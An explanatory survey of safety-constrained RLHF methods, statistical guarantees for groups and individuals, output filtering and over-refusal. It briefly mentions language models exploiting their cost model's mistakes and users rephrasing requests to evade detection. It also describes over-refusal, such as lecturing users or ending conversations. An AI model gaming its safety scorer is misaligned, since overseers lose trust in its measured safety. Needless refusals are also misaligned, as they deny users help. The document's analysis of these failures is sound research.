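Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, collected separate comparisons of how helpful and how harmless responses were. They used the first set to fit a reward model $R$ and the second to fit a cost model $C$, which gives more harmful responses a higher score. A response counts as safe if its cost is zero or less. Apart from the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model, training then aims for

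$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big]\le 0$$

Dai and colleagues maximised expected reward, as ordinary RLHF does, but also required the average harm score to be at most zero. To enforce this limit, they maximised the average of $R-\lambda C$, where $R$ is the reward, $C$ is the harm score, and $\lambda$ is a weight that rises while the average of $C$ is above zero and falls while it is below. After three rounds of this training, human evaluators found Alpaca-7B both more helpful and less harmful.

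### How safe responses offset unsafe ones

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) illustrates safety compensation with a model whose responses to two prompts have costs of −10 and +5. The average cost is −2.5, so the model meets the limit even though the second response is unsafe.

Penalizing harm does not solve the problem, because the penalty's weight falls once the average harm score is below zero. Even while the weight is high, a one-point change in the score counts the same in every case, so lowering one case's score from −10 to −15 offsets raising another's from 5 to 10. A model trained this way can become needlessly cautious on one topic while remaining dangerous on another.

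Peng and colleagues also observed the problem in training. They started with a model whose average cost was already below zero, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under the limit on average cost did not make it safer.

### Rectified policy optimization

Their remedy, rectified policy optimization, works as follows:

1. Replace the limit on the average with a limit on every response, $C(x,y)\le0$.
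2. Penalise only the positive part of the cost, $\{C\}^+=\max\{C,0\}$. A very safe response then counts as 0, like a barely safe one, so it cannot offset anything. In the two-prompt example, the average penalty is 2.5 instead of −2.5.
3. At each training step, have the model answer a batch of prompts, score the responses and split them into safe and unsafe ones.
4. Train on the safe responses for helpfulness alone. Train on the unsafe ones for a mixture of helpfulness and lower cost, in the ratio 1 to $\lambda$.
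5. Raise $\lambda$ in proportion to the batch's average penalty. It never falls, but it stops at a fixed maximum.

Peng and colleagues proved that penalising the positive part of each response's harm score is equivalent to limiting the harm of every response if $\lambda$ can grow without bound. They capped $\lambda$ because training becomes hard to control when it grows too fast. With a cap, developers again trade harm against helpfulness. If $\lambda$ is 4, for example, a response with a harm score of 0.5 loses 2 points, so it still scores best if it is 3 points more helpful than any safe response.

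The table compares the two methods on two small models.

| Model and training | Average cost | Safe, according to the cost model | Safe, according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, before safety training | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, rectified | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |
| Alpaca-7B, before safety training | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
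| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B, rectified | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |

On Llama 3.2 3B, Safe RLHF kept the average cost well below its limit, yet almost a quarter of the responses were unsafe. The new method reduced that share to less than a tenth. On Alpaca-7B, the two methods had similar average costs, but the share of unsafe responses fell from 9.4% with Safe RLHF to 3.9% with the new method.

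The stricter method did not make the models less helpful. On Llama 3.2 3B, the average reward rose by 0.16 from its starting level under the stricter method but fell by 1.20 under Safe RLHF. A plausible reason is that the stricter method does not optimize responses that are already safe for further safety.

The cost model that scored these responses was also used in training, so the language models may have learned to exploit its mistakes. GPT-4 rated far fewer responses safe, on a partly different set of prompts, but still rated the new method better.

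The penalty is still an average over training prompts, and a learned cost model scores the responses. Safe responses can no longer offset unsafe ones, but small improvements in many unsafe responses can offset one disastrous response. If a change lowers the cost of a hundred responses from 0.5 to 0 and raises the cost of another from 1 to 50, the total penalty falls by 1, so training favours the change. A low penalty in training also does not guarantee a safe response to a prompt outside the training set.

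Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, also penalise only positive costs, but they take the average first. In the two-prompt example, the average is −2.5, so their penalty is zero. They chose this because they think a limit on every response would make training brittle. "Certifiable" refers only to the average cost, which their method guarantees will exceed its limit by no more than a chosen amount if the penalty is weighted heavily enough. Human evaluators preferred the method's responses to those of existing methods in about 60% of comparisons.

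### What newer methods guarantee, and to whom

Three other approaches, from 2025 and 2026, each address a different weakness of the average limit.

| Approach | What it aims to ensure | Who can still get a harmful response |
|---|---|---|
| High-confidence limit | The average cost over all prompts is very probably below the limit | Anyone whose harmful response is offset by other people's safe ones |
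| Stochastic dominance | The whole range of costs is better than an older model's | Someone whose own prompt now gets a worse response than before |
| Control of the worst responses | The worst responses to each prompt are good, on average over prompts | Someone whose prompt the model always handles badly |

**High-confidence limits.** A developer who measures an average on a sample of prompts may simply be lucky. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, therefore keep some prompts out of training and use them for a final test. If the responses to $m$ test prompts have an average cost $\bar C$ and a standard deviation $s$, the model passes only if

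$$\bar C+t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m}\le 0$$

where $t$ depends on the confidence required and is about 1.28 for 90% confidence in a large test. If the model fails, the program returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

They ran 30 trials at 90% confidence, and none produced a model that broke the limit. If the true failure rate had been 10%, the chance of 30 successes would have been only 4%. In single trials with stricter limits, their method met every limit they tried, down to −12, while Safe RLHF failed at −9 and −12.

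The test makes the developer more certain about the average, but not about individual responses. Suppose 10% of responses have a cost of 50 and the rest have a cost of −10. The average is −4 and the standard deviation is 18. With 4,000 test prompts, the left-hand side of the formula is about −3.6, so the model passes easily. A larger test would only estimate the average more precisely. The guarantee also assumes that users will send the same mix of prompts as in training. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee can weaken if users rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection.

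*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses stochastic dominance to compare a model's full range of harm scores with that of a reference model, usually the model before safety training. If each model's responses are lined up from least to most harmful, the new model dominates when its response at every position is no more harmful than the reference model's. Severe harm then cannot become more common, whatever happens to the average.

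Training under this method only encourages dominance. Let $Q(q)$ be the cost at position $q$ in the line, from 0 for the least harmful response to 1 for the most harmful. The constraint is

$$\int_0^1\max\{Q_{\text{ref}}(q)-Q_{\text{new}}(q),\,0\}\,dq\ \ge\ \kappa$$

The measure adds up the improvements and ignores any position where the new model is worse. In the experiments, $\kappa$ was 10. A model could meet that requirement by lowering every cost in the safer half of the line by 20, even if it raised every cost in the more harmful half by 5. Chittepu and colleagues say that such reversals typically become small by the end of training, but they acknowledge that the measure does not certify dominance.

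They also tried versions that give more weight to the most harmful responses. The version that counts only those responses made 97% of a small model's outputs safe, according to the cost model, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF and 55% for the reference model. With equal weights, the share was 92%, no better than Safe RLHF. However, the reward model more often scored Safe RLHF's responses as more helpful than those of the version that reached 97%.

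Even true dominance would not protect every user, because it compares the sorted costs of responses to all prompts together. Suppose the reference model's responses to two prompts have costs of 5 and −5, and the new model's have costs of −5 and 4. When sorted, the costs improve from (−5, 5) to (−5, 4), so the new model dominates. But the person who sent the second prompt used to get a safe response and now gets an unsafe one.

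**Control of the worst responses.** A model can answer the same prompt well one time and terribly the next. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, build on a method that looks at the worst responses to each prompt separately. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G(x,Y))\big]$$

where $G$ is the reward minus the penalty for drifting from the starting model, $Y$ is a random response, and $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha$ is the average over the worst share $\alpha$ of responses. If a policy scores 1 on 99% of responses and −9 on the rest, its worst 10% of responses average 0, so this method prefers a policy that always scores 0.9.

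Liu and colleagues trained a single model that works at different values of $\alpha$. On a safety task, the worst 20% of its responses scored 8.54, where a higher score means less harm. A separate model trained for that share scored 8.58, while one trained on the worst 90%, which is close to an ordinary average, scored 5.57. These results are for a model with 70 million parameters, but they also tested models with up to 8 billion.

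Simple sampling is an inefficient way to study rare failures. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that using it to collect the worst 1% of responses would mean discarding the other 99%.

The objective also still averages over prompts. If the worst responses score 10 on one prompt and −8 on another, the average is positive. Scoring each prompt by its worst response protects a user from bad luck in the choice of words, but not a patient whose rare disease the model always gets wrong.

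Developers also still use the original kind of limit. In July 2026, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues proposed a way to apply it without retraining a model (*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*). In the simplest version, the model writes several responses and a program picks the one with the highest $R-\lambda C$. They describe this as a soft constraint, with $\lambda$ as the weight given to harm.

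### Checking each output before sending it

Training alone cannot make a forbidden response impossible, because a language model normally gives every possible text at least a tiny probability. A filter that checks each response before the user sees it can enforce a limit in every case, as long as a program can test the limit directly. For example, a filter on a pharmacy chatbot can compare every recommended dose with the maximum on the label and block any response with a dose above it. No program can test for harmfulness this directly, so developers usually filter by a learned score.

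They must then decide where to put the threshold. *MultiRisk* (Joshi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks a response against several thresholds in order of priority. The system withholds a response that seems too unsafe and can add a warning to one that seems too uncertain. The algorithm sets the thresholds from past examples and guarantees that the average loss for each measure, over new users, stays within a set limit.

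The budget in the simplest example limits how often the system refuses, because a user who gets no answer may leave the service. If each refusal counts as 1 point and the budget is an average of 0.05 points per response, the system may refuse at most 5% of the time. If 8% of the responses were too dangerous to send, at least 3% would still reach users. A developer who wanted a safety limit that held for every case would have to set the safety threshold first and accept however many refusals it led to.

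### Why 95% accuracy may mean nothing for one patient

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) examines how far a statistical guarantee can apply to individuals. Its example is a doctor who gives each patient a range for how much a drug will lower their blood pressure, such as 10 to 15 mmHg, and wants 95% of these ranges to be right. A marginal guarantee means that the 95% rate holds on average over all patients, while a conditional guarantee means that it holds for each kind of patient.

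A marginal guarantee alone would allow the ranges to be wrong for every patient under 25. If these patients were 4% of the total and the ranges were right for 99% of the others, the overall rate would still be 0.96 × 0.99 ≈ 95%. Young patients would not benefit from the accurate ranges for older patients.

A method called split conformal prediction provides a marginal guarantee with any prediction model:

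1. Use part of the data to build a model that predicts the drop in blood pressure.
2. Measure how far its predictions are from the truth for the remaining patients, say 999 of them.
3. Rank these errors and take the 950th smallest. If it is 4 mmHg, give every new patient the predicted drop plus or minus 4.

A new patient's error is equally likely to fall at any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being among the first 950. This argument assumes only that the new patient comes from the same population as the others. If the model predicts poorly for young patients, their errors are among the largest 5%.

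Earlier researchers proved that no useful method can give every individual a conditional guarantee without further assumptions. If patients differ on a continuous measurement, such as exact weight, the ranges must have infinite average length for almost all of them. Lee and Ren (2025) explain in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* that no earlier patient had exactly the same weight, so the data provide no information about how widely outcomes vary at that weight. A useless method can still meet the standard by predicting, with 95% probability, a change between minus and plus infinity, and otherwise making no prediction.

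### Protecting every group above a certain size

Barber and colleagues considered the weaker promise that the ranges are right at least 95% of the time in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. A doctor can keep this promise by giving ranges that are right 99.5% of the time overall, because even if all the errors fell on one group of 10%, its error rate would be 0.5% ÷ 10% = 5%.

In general, let $\alpha$ be the highest error rate allowed in any group and $\delta$ the share of the smallest protected group. It is enough to keep the overall error rate at or below

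$$\alpha\,\delta$$

Barber and colleagues proved that if patients differ on continuous measurements, no method can do substantially better than this crude solution. If the errors follow a bell curve, ranges that are right 99.5% of the time are 43% wider than ranges that are right 95% of the time. Protecting every group that makes up 1% of patients requires ranges that are right 99.95% of the time, which are 78% wider than the 95% ranges.

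The data requirements also grow. Split conformal prediction needs at least 199 held-out patients to give finite ranges at 99.5% coverage. To protect every group that makes up one in a million patients, it would need almost 20 million held-out patients.

A low enough overall rate of harmful responses also protects particular groups. If no group of at least 1% of users should get harmful responses more than 1% of the time, an overall rate of 0.01% is enough. Much higher overall rates allow severe failures in particular groups. After rectified policy optimization, 8.54% of the responses from Llama 3.2 3B were still unsafe. These could be spread evenly over all topics, or concentrated in topics that make up a tenth of the prompts, where 85% of the responses would then be unsafe.

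### What chosen groups and extra assumptions make possible

The guarantee becomes practical if the doctor chooses in advance which groups to protect. The simplest way is to divide patients into separate groups and apply split conformal prediction to each one. A 95% guarantee then requires at least 19 held-out patients per group, and more to keep the ranges from being erratic. Eight age bands, two sexes and 50 diagnoses make 800 groups, so the doctor would need at least 15,200 held-out patients, spread evenly across the groups.

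Barber and colleagues also give a method for overlapping groups. It gives each patient the widest of the ranges calculated for their groups. A 22-year-old with diabetes gets the wider of the ranges for young people and for people with diabetes. The groups can be defined by similarity, so that each patient is protected as part of a group of the patients most like them.

This works only if the collection of groups is simple enough for the amount of data. Barber and colleagues measure complexity by the largest number of patients whom the groups can separate in every possible way. For groups of similar patients, the complexity is one more than the number of measurements used to compare them, or 21 for 20 measurements. When the number of patients is far larger than the complexity, the researchers' ranges are nearly as narrow as this kind of method could give if the whole population were known.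 If the complexity is more than about twice the number of patients, a slightly stronger form of the guarantee is no easier to achieve than protection for every possible group.

A doctor can instead assume that similar patients have similar outcomes. Conditional guarantees then become possible, but only in the limit, as the amount of data grows without bound. The assumption also fails for the patients who most need protection, such as someone who reacts quite differently from otherwise similar people because of one gene.

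Lee and Ren propose a compromise. They let the error rate vary from patient to patient but limit an overall measure of it that gives extra weight to high rates, which in the main version is the root mean square. An average error rate of 5% would allow up to 5% of patients to get ranges that are always wrong, while a root mean square of 5% would allow at most 0.25%, because $0.05^2=0.0025$. In practice, their method controls error rates averaged over similar patients, so it can still miss an unusual individual. They tested it in simulations and on measurements of abalone, a kind of shellfish.

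As with the methods for learning different groups' preferences, someone has to decide which groups matter. Patients whose problem nobody thought to list get only the average guarantee. They would need someone to review their own case, which the right to be an exception would entitle them to.

### Refusals of harmless requests

A model can meet almost any safety limit by refusing to answer, so strict limits tend to produce refusals that protect nobody. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a five-point scale for the severity of refusals. At 1, the model answers directly. At 3, it clearly refuses and offers little else. At 5, it also refuses safe related requests, lectures the user or ends the conversation. To discourage refusals, the training includes harmless prompts with their own reward, which averages a helpfulness score and a score for not refusing.

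A count of refusals isn't enough to show whether a model is too cautious. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests 19 models on biological research, uses 141 prompts for its main comparison and a separate set of 15 that a model should refuse because they have no defensive, diagnostic or medical purpose. Each model gets every prompt five times, and a well-aligned model should refuse at least 95% of the second set, or 72 of 75 attempts. A model that refused everything would also pass this part of the test, so the result is useful only alongside those for legitimate research.

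Where the limit comes from also affects how often a model refuses. Pandit and colleagues label a response unsafe if it contains anything that could help someone do harm, whatever the user seems to intend, so a locksmith and a burglar who ask the same question get the same refusal. The researchers leave the question of intent for later work.

### When every response breaks the limit

Suppose two people ask, in the same words, how many tablets of a common medicine are dangerous. One is a parent whose child has just swallowed some, and the other is thinking of taking an overdose. Using invented numbers, a full answer could cause a loss of 50 points for the second person, and a refusal could cause a loss of 30 for the parent. Both exceed a limit of 10 points per person. A response that gives no number but tells them to call a poison centre or emergency services at once may keep both losses below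 the limit.

Sometimes no such third response exists, so a developer who sets a limit that holds for every case also needs a rule for cases where no response meets it. The rule could be to choose the response with the smallest maximum loss, as Scanlon's test would suggest, or to pass the conversation to a person.

Research on safe training usually avoids this problem by assumption or definition. Peng and colleagues assume that every prompt has a response exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe. Chittepu and colleagues, in their work on high-confidence limits, define "No Solution Found" as safe. They leave the next step to the developer. The developer might go back to the base model, but that model may be less safe than the one that failed the test.

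### Mistakes by the judge

A limit on a learned score is only as reliable as the score. Pandit and colleagues used the cost model from Safe RLHF to score a response to a novelist who wanted a realistic scene in which a character picks a lock. The response said that this was unrealistic without a lockpick and suggested a locksmith. The cost model gave it a harm score of 0.80, which counts as unsafe, and gave 0.70 to a response that refused to help someone obtain secret government data. Pandit and colleagues think the cost model reacts to words such as "dangerous" and "unethical", even in a refusal. If so, a harmful response that avoids such words may pass.

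They trace part of the problem to the training data. A set of $k$ responses has only $k$ safe-or-unsafe labels but $k(k-1)/2$ possible comparisons. Twenty responses have 20 labels and 190 comparisons, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels. A harmless response that loses many comparisons to even safer ones can then get an unsafe score.

Leaving out the labels creates a different problem, because comparisons determine only the gaps between scores, not which score counts as zero. The high-confidence method and the dominance method both fit their cost models to comparisons alone. A guarantee that the average cost is below zero is hard to interpret if zero has no fixed meaning. Dominance avoids this problem because it compares two models on the same scale, so the position of zero makes no difference.

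Pandit and colleagues trained a new judge on labels alone, and it agreed with people about 92% of the time. Even that rate leaves many mistakes when harm is rare. Suppose a judge is right 92% of the time about both harmful and harmless responses, and 100 of 10,000 responses are harmful. A filter that follows its verdicts blocks 792 harmless responses and lets 8 harmful ones reach users, even though those 8 met the limit on the score.

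### Who decides how much harm is too much

A cost model is trained on annotators' labels, so a limit on every response can still depend on an aggregate opinion. If most annotators see nothing wrong with an insult to a minority, the model gives the insult a low cost, and the insult satisfies the limit every time.

The size of the limit matters just as much. A limit of 60 points would not protect the chatbot user who loses 50, and a limit of 10 would not protect someone who loses 9.9, even if the others gain very little.

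In *MultiRisk*, the provider chooses the budgets according to its own preferences and circumstances, so it also decides how to balance a user's safety against the risk of losing customers. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues would adapt the limit to the setting, tolerating almost no harm in medicine and more in a general assistant. But people also ask general assistants about their health, and a wrong answer from one can hurt them just as badly.

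Liu and colleagues let users choose their own level of caution. This works well for risks that fall only on the user, such as upsetting scenes in a story. It works less well for the gullible users in the experiment on targeted manipulation, who might choose the setting that harms them. And it cannot protect someone the user wants to harass, because the user controls the setting.
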